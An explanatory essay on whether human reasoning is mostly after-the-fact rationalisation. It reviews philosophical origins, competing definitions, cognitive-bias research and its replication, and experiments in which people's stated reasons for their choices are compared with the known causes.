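# Is human reason mainly after-the-fact rationalisation? The evidence from psychology

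## What the claim says and how it could be tested

The rationaliser picture is the view that human reasoning mostly justifies judgements people have already reached through intuition, habit, emotion or self-interest. On this view, people look for reasons that make their judgements seem sound to others, and often to themselves. Philosophers held versions of the view long before psychologists began to test it, and psychologists still disagree about how much of ordinary thinking it describes.

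Reasoning here means consciously considering premises as grounds for a conclusion. A traveller who compares two fares, adds the cost of a taxi and chooses the train is reasoning. An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps behind it, as when someone hears a friend's voice on the phone and knows at once that something is wrong. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or consistency. Intuitions can be correct, and people can reason carefully and still show a bias.

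### Origins of the idea

The best-known early source of the claim is the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He meant that reason alone cannot motivate people. They can use reason to work out which road leads to town, but they will set off only if they want to be there. Reason still affects what they do, since they will turn round if they learn that they have the wrong road. Hume is therefore more a forerunner of the rationaliser picture than a supporter of it. Friedrich Nietzsche came closer in 1886, when he accused other philosophers of starting from "a desire of the heart" and seeking reasons for it afterwards (quoted in Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016, *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*).

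The word "rationalisation" entered psychology in April 1908, when Ernest Jones, a British physician and follower of Sigmund Freud, read a paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" to the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg. In the paper, reprinted in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (Jones, 1913), he wrote that everyone feels obliged to give "a connected, logical, and continuous account of himself", and that people who have done something irrational supply a false explanation that sounds rational. Freud (1929), in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, credited the paper with giving psychoanalysis "an indispensable term".

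Jones asked his audience to imagine a man who grows up among Baptists. The man dislikes the thought of believing something only because his friends do, so he examines the evidence for and against Baptism. He is already so attached to it that almost any argument for it satisfies him, and he ends up sure that the evidence convinced him. A man from a Catholic background hears the same arguments and rejects them with scorn. Jones concluded that upbringing instils a belief by making the arguments for it seem more sensible.

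The example is shrewd but invented, and Jones rested a very large claim on material of this kind. He maintained that the "large majority" of a normal person's mental processes arise from sources the person does not suspect. He also proposed that when people find it absurd to ask where a belief came from, and resist the question, we may suspect a hidden and unwelcome origin. Under that rule, a denial can be treated as evidence of a hidden origin, which makes the suspicion very hard to disprove.

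Later writers have made similarly broad claims. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, for instance, holds that moral judgements mostly come from intuition and that the arguments for them come afterwards. Yong, Li and Kanazawa (2021), in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, propose calling humans "the rationalizing animal". They argue that people want a coherent story about themselves and the world, and that evolution has favoured minds that sometimes sacrifice accuracy to keep one. They do not deny that humans can be rational, and they admit that the idea that only humans rationalise is speculative, since animals cannot be asked for their reasons.

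### Two definitions of rationalisation

For Schwitzgebel and Ellis, rationalisation begins when a person favours a conclusion because of some factor, such as self-interest, that has little bearing on whether the conclusion is true. That factor then biases the person's search for reasons but does not appear among the reasons they end up with. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't hand out correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet ones last week, and that almost everyone keeps such money. If she had seen a stranger pocket the bill, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

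Reaching the conclusion first is not enough to count as rationalisation in their sense. They imagine a study in which ice-cream manufacturers report that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader may decide at once that the study must be poor and only then look for the flaw. The reader had good grounds for suspicion, so looking for the flaw afterwards does no harm.

In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) instead describes rationalisation as acting and then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. In rational action the beliefs and desires come first. A man shoots an attacker because he wants to live and believes the attacker will kill him unless he shoots. A man who rationalises shoots first and concludes from this that the other man must have been a threat. Cushman thinks rationalisation is often useful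 because it lets people learn from their own habits and instincts.

The definitions pick out different cases. A driver who brakes from habit at a familiar corner, and afterwards says she thought a child might run out, rationalises in Cushman's sense. Schwitzgebel and Ellis would not count her, because neither self-interest nor prejudice influenced her. Dana fits their definition better than Cushman's, because she makes her excuses before she walks off with the money. Ellis and Schwitzgebel made this point in a reply printed alongside Cushman's article. They wrote that people often rationalise in advance, and that Dana might have given the money back if she had found no passable excuse. Cushman accepted in his response that there must be at least two kinds of rationalisation, one self-serving and the other able to improve later thinking.

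The definitions share the ordinary meaning of rationalisation, which is producing reasons for a judgement or action that those reasons did not cause.

### Order, cause and insensitivity

The rationaliser picture combines three claims. The order claim is that the judgement comes before the reasons the person gives for it. The cause claim is that those reasons neither produce nor sustain the judgement. The insensitivity claim is that the judgement would stay the same if someone refuted the reasons or if the evidence were different. Writers often conflate these claims, but one can be true while another is false.

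Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they can prove it, so the order claim is true of them. But they give up the theorem if they find a counterexample, and if they find a proof, they then believe the theorem because of the proof. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a similar process that can begin with prejudice, which they call basis shifting. A person adopts an opinion out of bias, looks into the matter and happens to find grounds that fully support it, and from then on holds the opinion because of those grounds.

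Sometimes the verdict and the reasons take shape together, so neither clearly comes first. Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak, who also replied to Cushman, describe research on hard choices in which people begin to favour the considerations that support their eventual choice before they have made it.

Suppose a nurse reads a patient's temperature, looks the patient over and calls a doctor. She explains that the temperature was high, but in fact the patient's breathing alarmed her, though she never noticed herself attending to it. The order claim is false of her, because she had her stated reason in mind before she judged, but the cause claim is true. Her judgement still responded to the evidence. She would have called the doctor even if the thermometer had turned out to be faulty, but not if the patient had been breathing normally. A test of the insensitivity claim therefore has to specify whether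 it changes the stated reason or the evidence as a whole.

A belief can also become insensitive to reasons after it has formed. For example, someone reads about a clinical trial, concludes that a medicine works, and still believes it after the researchers withdraw their results. The report came before the belief and caused it, so in this case the order and cause claims are false and only the insensitivity claim is true.

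Researchers could test all three claims on a manager who rejects a job applicant and cites a spelling mistake in the covering letter. To check the order claim, they would need to know whether the manager had already lost interest in the applicant, perhaps from a score the manager wrote down before opening the letter. To check the cause claim, they would give the manager a letter with the same mistake from an applicant the manager likes, with an equally good record. If that applicant gets an interview, the mistake did not decide the rejection. To check insensitivity, they would tell the manager that a typist at the agency introduced the mistake and see whether the rejection stands.

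According to Ellis and Schwitzgebel, people often look for a new reason at that point. The manager, for example, finds a gap in the applicant's employment history. This suggests rationalisation but doesn't prove it, since someone with two good reasons will also mention the second when the first fails.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two questions, which correspond to the favoured applicant and the typist. Would the person have stayed about as confident without those reasons? Would the person still have thought the reasons good enough without the preference? A yes to the first or a no to the second points to rationalisation. The questions are meant as aids to diagnosis rather than a definition, because both can mislead. Strongly motivated people sometimes give up when they can't find a passable reason, and habitual rationalisers sometimes hit on an excellent one. If the job is proofreading,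 for example, a spelling mistake may be a good reason to reject someone the manager happened to dislike.

Experimenters can't watch a manager make the same decision again for the first time with one detail changed, so they compare groups or vary the cases. In a 2002 experiment that Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner asked people to assess college applicants. Some applicants had high entrance-test scores and a mediocre school record, and others had the reverse. Photographs showed some as Black and some as White. The participants then ranked how much each criterion should count. Those who had scored high on an earlier measure of prejudice tended to give more weight to whichever criterion the Black applicant was weak on. A settled opinion about the value of test scores can't explain that, because the weight given to them changed with the applicant. The result fits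 the cause claim well, but it shows a group tendency and can't identify which participants were rationalising.

The same method can produce evidence of reasoning. "Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive", a reply to Cushman by the psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer, reports interviews with adolescents and adults about pushing one person to his death to save five others. In the first study 81% said that this would be wrong, and nearly half of them gave the reason that the victim was not involved in the situation. In the second study the researchers changed that detail so that the person pushed had tried to kill the five, and only 27% thought the push wrong.

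The reason people gave predicted what would change their minds, which is strong evidence against insensitivity but weaker evidence against the cause claim. A gut feeling about guilt and innocence would have changed with the same detail, and people might then have mentioned the victim's innocence without having reasoned from it.

### When reasons cannot help a conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *The Bottom Line*, an essay on how to think well, that if a judgement is insensitive to reasons, the reasons given for it can't make it any more likely to be true.

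He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs are evidence of which box it is in. A blue stamp, for example, is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs in favour of B and leaves out any that favour A. A curious inquirer lists all the signs and weighs them before writing that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

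The difference is easy to put in terms of probability. Someone who learns only that a person has written "B" should multiply the odds on box B by

P(writes "B" | diamond in B) ÷ P(writes "B" | diamond in A),

where P(x | y) is the probability of x given y. If the owners know nothing about what is in their boxes, the arguer is equally likely to write "B" in either case. The ratio is 1, and odds that were even stay even. Suppose that an inquirer names the right box 85 times in 100, wherever the diamond is. The ratio is then 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, and even odds rise to 85%. However many lines the arguer adds above the conclusion, the arguer's ratio remains 1.

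This applies only to a conclusion that the writer will not change. *Against the Bottom Line*, by gRR, objects that people always reach a conclusion intuitively, then look for support, then check the support and discard what fails. Others answered that if the checking can still overturn a conclusion, it isn't yet a bottom line. What matters then is how reliable the whole procedure is, including the checking. On that reading, Yudkowsky's argument does not count against the mathematician with an unproved theorem, because it needs the insensitivity claim as well as the order claim.

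The arguer's facts still have value. Box B does have a blue stamp, and a listener can take that into account while allowing for what a paid advocate would leave out. As a commenter on gRR's post observed, setting out to prove a particular theorem doesn't make the proof any less correct.

A conclusion that no argument could shift may still be a good one if a good process led to it. Yudkowsky describes a driver who hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones and looks for reasons to wait. The driver's safety depends on the rule that actually determined the decision, which was "Never repair anything expensive." The nurse's alarm came from a much better rule, even if she was wrong about what prompted it. Yudkowsky meant the essay as a caution about one's own thinking and warned against using it to dismiss other people, since a clever arguer can still say something true, such as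 that the sun is shining.

### "Mainly" as a claim about frequency

One clear case is enough to prove that rationalisation happens, but showing that human reason is *mainly* rationalisation requires knowing what proportion of the time the reasons people give have no influence on what they think or do. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that the proportion is high but concede that there is no straightforward way to measure it. Collecting more examples doesn't help much. Yong and colleagues say their own evidence is akin to "sampling on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the thing being studied.

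Cushman writes that people "rationalize all the time", while Dahl and Waltzer think rationalisation is rare and confined to choices between nearly equal options. This disagreement is partly about how to define reasoning. Dahl and Waltzer define it as forming beliefs or decisions in accordance with considerations that people articulate and endorse, and they allow that it can be very quick. Many judgements that count as reasoning on this definition would count as intuitions on the stricter one, which requires people to weigh premises consciously.

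The remaining objections are about evidence. The psychologist Tom Stafford argues that experimenters are good at showing that an effect exists but tend to neglect its size. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann cite studies that followed people over time, in which attitudes predicted later behaviour far better than past behaviour predicted later attitudes. Cushman took these objections seriously but replied that we should expect laboratory effects to be small, because experimenters usually trick people into arbitrary choices, from which there is little to learn. Someone drawn to one holiday over another in a travel agency, by contrast, may have a real preference to explain.

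No one can consistently argue that all reasoning is rationalisation, because anyone who offers evidence for that claim expects the evidence to change some minds. Dahl and Waltzer remark, for example, that Cushman presumably regards his own arguments as reasons and not as rationalisations.

How far the true figure falls below that limit depends partly on which decisions are studied. Dahl and Waltzer expect rationalisation to be most common when people struggle to choose between comparable options, and they think most everyday situations are much less ambiguous. If they are right, an experimenter who studies only close calls could find rationalisation in most participants and still learn little about their other decisions.

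## The main cognitive biases and which of them bear on the claim

Writers who doubt the power of reason often point to cognitive biases. Many of the best-known biases were described by the Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They recalled that their work began in 1969, when Kahneman invited Tversky to speak at a seminar on applied psychology and the two started talking afterwards about errors of judgement (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983).

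The research that followed is known as the heuristics-and-biases programme. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard question with an easier one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) illustrated the idea with eyesight. People judge how far away something is partly by how sharply they see it. That usually works, because distant things look more blurred, but people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days. These errors show that people are relying on sharpness. Tversky and Kahneman looked for similar errors in judgements of probability, so they needed questions on which a plausible rule of thumb gives the wrong answer.

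### Six biases and the experiments behind them

People who rely on *availability* judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman had participants listen to lists of well-known men and women, then asked which sex had more names. Participants wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names. Most people also think that a word picked at random from an English text is more likely to start with r than to have r as its third letter. Words like "road" come to mind more easily than words like "car", but r is more common as the third letter.

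Another rule of thumb is to judge probability by resemblance. In one experiment, participants read personality sketches that supposedly came from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some heard that 70 of the 100 were engineers, and others that only 30 were. Everyone read the same sketches, so the odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times as high for those who heard 70. But both sets of participants gave nearly the same probabilities. Even when a sketch contained nothing relevant, they put the chance that it described an engineer at 50%.

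Resemblance also helps to explain the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. It is a mistake because every case of both is also a case of the one. In the best-known demonstration, from 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

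Maya Bar-Hillel found a related mistake in gambling. She let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most chose the run of seven, although its probability is slightly lower, at 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Tversky and Kahneman thought the same error makes people too hopeful about projects in which many steps must all go well.

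*Anchoring* is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median answer was 25% after the wheel landed on 10 and 45% after it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A half-finished calculation can also act as an anchor. School students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same product starting from 1 gave a median of 512.

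To measure *overconfidence*, researchers ask people for a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown figure, such as the value of a stock index on a certain day. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true figure fell outside the range about 30% of the time instead of 2%. They attributed at least part of this to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and move too little in either direction.

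They tested the idea on 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. Some participants named values that they were 90% sure were too high or too low. Others saw the typical answers and gave their own odds that these were too high or too low. Those odds should also have been 9 to 1, but were 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since outcomes to which they gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. Changing the question produced underconfidence in the second group, who gave an average chance of 34% to outcomes that happened 26% of the time.

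*Framing* is the effect on people's choices of describing the same options differently. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, describe a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and one programme will save 200 of them for certain. The alternative has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people take the certain option. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option means 400 people will die, most people choose the gamble.

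*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate what one could have known beforehand. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events and told some of them how the events had ended. He then asked how likely they would have thought each outcome without knowing how the events had ended. Those told the outcome gave it a higher probability than those who were not.

### Which biases could be evidence of rationalisation

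Rationalisation involves producing reasons, but participants in the wheel experiment gave a number without being asked to defend it. They also had no preferred figure for African membership of the United Nations. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the biases they described were "not attributable to motivational effects" such as wishful thinking, and noted that several of the errors occurred even when participants were rewarded for correct answers.

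The catalogue therefore has to be sorted before anyone can use it as evidence for the rationaliser picture.

| Kind of bias | Examples | What goes wrong | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with no prior belief to defend | Anchoring, framing, availability, the conjunction fallacy | A shortcut or the wording of a question produces a poor answer | None of the three claims, unless researchers also ask for reasons |
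| Effects of an existing belief | Confirmation bias; belief bias (accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable); myside bias | People look for evidence or arguments that fit what they already think, or judge them more kindly | Mainly the insensitivity claim |
| Explanations made up afterwards | Confabulation | People sincerely give a false account of why they chose something | The cause claim, and sometimes the order claim |

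Anchoring experiments show that an intuition was poor, but not whether anyone justified it, because they don't ask participants for their reasons. The anchor does influence people who would probably not mention it as a reason. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in a technical report with the same title as their later article, wrote that people are rarely aware of the basis of their impressions. A participant who explained the figure of 45% by talking about the number of new African states, and left out the wheel, would probably be giving a false explanation. But we would learn that only by asking for the explanation and comparing it with the known influence of the wheel. An experiment on confabulation could do this, using anchoring as the known cause.

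The effects of existing belief also need careful interpretation. A juror who suspects the defendant from the start may notice mostly the damaging testimony and become more certain because of it. Her reasoning is biased, but the cause claim is false for her increase in confidence. She would fit the rationaliser picture better if she had been certain from the start and had cited the testimony only because other jurors wanted a reason.

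Some biases are hard to classify because their cause may not be clear from the error alone. Tversky and Kahneman report a study by Loren and Jean Chapman, who showed people patients' drawings, each with a diagnosis, and then asked how often certain features went with certain diagnoses. Participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when those patients had drawn them less often than other patients had. Tversky and Kahneman put this down to availability, because suspicion and eyes are closely linked in people's minds, but a prior belief about suspicious people could equally explain it.

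Hindsight bias is a harder case still, because some of the change in people's estimates after they learn an outcome is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks an army's chance of winning a war was either 80% or 20%, and finds the two equally believable, so her overall estimate is 50%. If she learns that the army won, she should give the 80% figure four times the weight of the 20% figure. Her estimate of the chance the army had all along should then rise to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. But Fischhoff wanted to know what people would have said without knowing the outcome, and her correct answer to that is still 50%.

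Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overstate how likely they had thought it was. This false report of an earlier state of mind is close to confabulation, but it would be a stretch to call it rationalisation, because the person may not care about the outcome and need not have offered any reasons. The bias matters more as a warning about method. People who know an outcome are unreliable about what they thought before it, so researchers can't test the claim that judgements come before reasons simply by asking people which came first.

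### Oeberst and Imhoff's common recipe

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, argue that existing beliefs explain far more of the catalogue than psychologists have recognised. They take 17 biases that researchers have mostly studied separately and propose that all of them are variants of confirmation bias. Each arises when someone holds a basic belief and then processes information in a way that fits it. They need only six beliefs:

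- **My experience is a reasonable reference.** People overestimate how much others notice them, sense their feelings, grasp what they mean and share their opinions. They also assume that others resemble them.
- **I make correct assessments of the world.** People see bias in others more than in themselves, and partisans on both sides think the same news report is slanted against them.
- **I am good.** People rate themselves above average, take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances.
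- **My group is a reasonable reference.** People give their own group precedence and think of it as typical of a larger category.
- **My group is good.** People see their own group in a better light, excuse its members' bad behaviour and take criticism better from insiders.
- **People's attributes, not their context, shape outcomes.** People explain what others do by character more than by situation, and judge a decision by how it turned out.

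Oeberst and Imhoff describe how this might work in someone who feels nervous. He asks himself how much others notice his nervousness rather than how they see him in general. He attends to signs that fit, such as his rapid speech, and ignores those that don't, such as his still arms and legs. He then assumes that others are using the same signs and drawing the same conclusion. As a result, he overestimates how visible his inner state is, a bias called the illusion of transparency.

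No step requires a wish to believe anything. People could come to trust their own assessments because they are so often right about things like where they left their keys or whether night will follow day. Oeberst and Imhoff also cite a 1978 experiment in which Mark Snyder and William Swann asked some participants to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and others whether the stranger was an introvert. Participants had no stake in the answer, but the hypothesis they were given still guided their search and led them to confirm it. Confirmation bias therefore extends beyond motivated reasoning, though Oeberst and Imhoff accept that motives can strengthen any of the biases.

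Oeberst and Imhoff also distinguish their proposal from Bayesian updating, in which a person starts with a prior probability and revises it in the light of evidence to reach a posterior. Two Bayesians with different priors can end up with different posteriors, but on the standard account they agree about how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Oeberst and Imhoff think that prior beliefs change how people see the evidence and which evidence they look for or remember.

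If they are right, many judgements depend on beliefs that people seldom examine, which would only partly support the rationaliser picture. The nervous man's basic belief comes before his reasons, but he concludes that everyone can see he is nervous after considering his rapid speech, and because of it.

According to Oeberst and Imhoff, making people search for information that contradicts the underlying belief should weaken any of the listed biases, and repeated failures to weaken them this way would count against the model. Instructions to "consider the opposite" have already reduced confirmation bias, anchoring and hindsight bias. More deliberation without such direction does not reliably help, and may increase bias. The success of these instructions counts against the insensitivity claim, because people's judgements change when they think of reasons on the other side.

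The proposal also implies that biases based on the same belief should be correlated. Someone who overestimates how nervous she looks should also tend to overestimate how many people share her opinions, and these two biases should be more closely correlated than biases based on different beliefs. Each bias should also strengthen people's trust in their own judgement, since it appears to confirm what they thought. Oeberst and Imhoff would regard it as strong evidence against the model if having one bias weakened the biases that stem from that trust.

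The test with opposite reasons has a loophole. The instruction is expected to work only to the extent that it changes how people process information, so a defender could blame any failure on a weak instruction unless the experimenters had separately measured whether the instruction had that effect.

Another of their predictions, which bears directly on rationalisation, is that people can process information in a biased way only while they can justify doing so. They expect people who notice a bias and cannot justify it to try to correct it, and to succeed if they know how. This resembles the suggestion that Dana might have handed back the $20 if she had found no passable excuse. Reasons that merely permit a conclusion still limit it somewhat, because people give up the conclusion when they can no longer find such reasons.

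*Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning* (Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff, 2025) compares the proposal with Dan Simon and Stephen Read's theory that people adjust their beliefs and their reading of the evidence to each other until the two fit. Oeberst and colleagues suggest that beliefs mostly shape the reading of evidence, rather than the reverse, when the belief is strong, or when an experimenter has planted it and it meets no rival belief or clear evidence against it. In a 2013 study by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, for instance, people who played prosecutor or defence counsel read the same mixed evidence as favouring their own side. If strong beliefs turned out to have no more effect than weak ones, that would count against the suggestion.

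Oeberst and colleagues admit that most research has measured either how beliefs affect the way people handle information or how information changes beliefs, but rarely both. This leaves the insensitivity claim largely open, because someone who gives an objection too little weight may still end up less confident than before.

### Which effects replicated

The Many Labs projects repeated some of these experiments on a large scale, with dozens of research teams running identical procedures. Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, one showed weak support and two failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a larger preregistered project, tested 28 findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and 15 replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance.

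The projects report effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.6 means that about 73% of the higher-scoring group score above the lower group's average, compared with 51% for a *d* of 0.03.

| Effect | Original *d* | Replication *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
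| Framing of the disease problem | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Gambler's fallacy about past rolls | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Framing of a discount | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Less-is-better effect | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Money priming | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Moral cleansing | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Vertical position and power | 0.55 | 0.03 |

Anchoring replicated best. All four questions, which included the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, produced a significant effect in each of the 36 samples. The effect appears larger than in the original study, but that study used a different design, so the increase may not mean much. In the gambler's fallacy experiment, people imagined walking in on a man rolling dice. They guessed he had been rolling for longer if they saw three sixes than if they saw two sixes and a three.

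In the discount problem, which *Many Labs 2* repeated, people can save a small sum by going to another branch of a shop 20 minutes away. In the original study, 68% would make the trip to save on a cheap item and 29% to save the same amount on an expensive one. *Many Labs 2* found 49% and 32%. The original *d* of 0.88 in the table is converted from the published odds ratio in the standard way. In the less-is-better effect, people think a friend is more generous for giving a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost up to $50 than for giving a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost up to $500.

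Neither project tested the conjunction fallacy, hindsight bias or overconfident ranges. The first did test one effect of existing opinion. People agreed more with a sentence praising "a little rebellion" if they thought George Washington had said it than if they thought Osama bin Laden had (*d* = 0.32). That need not be irrational, since the two men would have meant different things by it.

The last four rows of the table concern social priming, the idea that a word, image or object can change people's unrelated judgements or behaviour without their noticing. Psychologists once treated priming findings as leading evidence that much behaviour is automatic. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. If such cues governed behaviour, people's explanations of what they do would usually miss the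 cause, which would strongly support the cause claim.

Replications of priming experiments found almost no effect. In the flag experiment, participants estimated the time of day in four photographs and then answered questions on political issues. For half of them, two of the photographs contained an American flag. The original researchers had found that people who saw the flags gave more conservative answers. Klein and colleagues used the same photographs with nearly 4,900 people in the United States and found no difference. They also checked the possible influences that the original researchers had suggested, such as how strongly participants identified as American, and none of them revealed an effect. In the money experiment, a faint picture of $100 bills behind a questionnaire had no effect on support for the existing social system. Both effects were also absent among people who did the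 priming task first.

The original study of moral cleansing had 27 participants. Those who copied out a story about sabotaging a colleague rated cleaning products as more desirable than those who copied out a story about helping one. Among about 7,000 participants in *Many Labs 2*, the two groups' average ratings were identical, at 3.95 out of 7. The remaining study had found that people rated a manager as more powerful when a longer line placed the manager higher in a diagram. That effect almost disappeared in *Many Labs 2*.

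Four failed replications do not refute every claim about priming, but they remove much of the reason to think that trivial cues routinely steer people. The results are a problem for anyone who cites the list of biases as evidence that reason is mainly rationalisation. The classic biases that replicated best are errors people make without having a belief to defend, and the priming effects, which would have been more direct evidence against people's own explanations, failed to replicate.

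### Biases as reasonable shortcuts

Some psychologists, most famously Gerd Gigerenzer, reply that many so-called biases come from sensible habits. As Oeberst and Imhoff summarise the argument, people have incomplete knowledge, imperfect memories and limited capacity, so using a simple rule may be rational. Such rules may also be accurate in most real situations and fail mainly in artificial laboratory tasks.

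Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths express a similar idea in terms of limited computing resources. Thinking takes time and effort, so a rational person should stop when the next step would improve accuracy too little to justify the effort. This can produce anchoring. Suppose someone starts from an anchor 40 points away from the best estimate she could reach, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. The first four steps would remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes more than 4 points, she should stop after the third. Her answer will then be biased by 5 points towards the anchor, even though she has used her effort well.

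Tversky and Kahneman would accept part of this. In their 1974 article, they called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective" and compared them with a visual system that nobody would want to do without. But the shortcut defence suits some biases better than others. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so it is a bad starting point for an estimate about it. If participants stopped early only to save effort, higher rewards should have made them adjust further, but Tversky and Kahneman found that rewards did not help. Lieder and Griffiths's idea could hold despite that result if people did not expect more thought to improve their answers.

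The errors also occur outside artificial tasks. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of experienced research psychologists who trusted small samples too much and therefore planned real studies with samples that were too small. Experienced flight instructors noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth landing and better after harsh criticism of a rough one, and concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an unusually good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one will usually be closer to the trainee's average whatever the instructor says.

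Whether a bias is reasonable is a separate question from whether people rationalise. Oeberst and Imhoff similarly distinguish explaining a bias from evaluating it. Someone can use an excellent shortcut and then make up a story about how she reached her answer, like the nurse whose alarm came from a patient's breathing. The flight instructors made a mistake in reasoning but reported their reasons correctly, since what they had seen of trainees' landings did convince them.

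### Why failure rates on bias tasks mislead

A bias that replicates in every laboratory may still be rare outside it. To find out whether people use a certain rule of thumb, researchers have to choose questions on which the rule gives the wrong answer, because on any other question people who use the rule give the same answer as people who know the truth. Tversky and Kahneman, for example, asked about r because they needed letters that are more common in third place than at the start of words. If a letter were more common at the start, people relying on availability would have answered correctly.

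Suppose a rule of thumb is right in 95 everyday cases out of 100, and researchers build their experiment from the other five. If 80% of participants follow the rule, 80% will get the experimental questions wrong. In daily life the same habit would cause errors in 0.8 × 5%, or 4%, of cases. The experiment is sound evidence that people use the rule, but its failure rate is twenty times too high as an estimate of how often the rule causes errors in daily life.

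The Many Labs projects do not solve this problem. Their organisers chose effects partly because the experiments were short and could run in a web browser, and did not claim that the selection was representative. Replicating an effect shows that people still make the error on a particular question, but not how often they face similar questions in everyday life.

Everyday errors could also be more common than sceptics of laboratory tasks would expect. The instructors' mistake is possible wherever performance varies and people react to the extremes, as parents, teachers and managers do all the time. Experience doesn't reliably correct such errors either. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people could discover their overconfidence by counting how often the predictions they were 90% sure of came true, but that hardly anyone groups predictions that way.

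To find the true rate of error, researchers would need a fair sample of the judgements people actually make, together with the right answers. Even that rate would not show how often people rationalise, because people can rationalise a correct conclusion. Dana's excuses would have been rationalisations even if she had been entitled to the money.

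## Experiments that check people's explanations against the known cause

To show that someone's explanation of a choice is false, researchers have to know what caused the choice. They seldom know this in everyday life, but in a laboratory they can introduce a cause themselves. They randomly assign people to one of two situations that differ in a single feature and compare what the two groups choose. If the groups differ reliably, the feature caused the difference. The researchers then ask people to explain their choices and note whether anyone mentions the feature.

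People who sincerely give an explanation other than the known cause are confabulating, so these experiments mainly test the cause claim. They also bear on introspection, which is first-person access to one's own mental states or processes, rather than inference from behaviour. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) compare introspection to hearing a song play in your head. Someone who notices herself humming and concludes that a song must be playing in her head has inferred it, as an onlooker would.

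### Stockings and swinging cords

The most famous of these experiments grew out of a failed attempt to influence shoppers through the smell of clothes on display. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that the smell had no effect, but the position of the clothes did. In one version, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. If position had made no difference, each pair would have been chosen about 13 times, but the pair on the far right was chosen almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

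When the interviewer asked people why they had chosen their pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it. Many looked worried, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or the interviewer was mad.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on older experiments. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. Most people missed it until Maier casually put a cord in motion, and then they typically found it within 45 seconds. When Maier asked where the idea had come from, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. A psychology professor said it came from picturing monkeys swinging from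 trees. Maier showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped.

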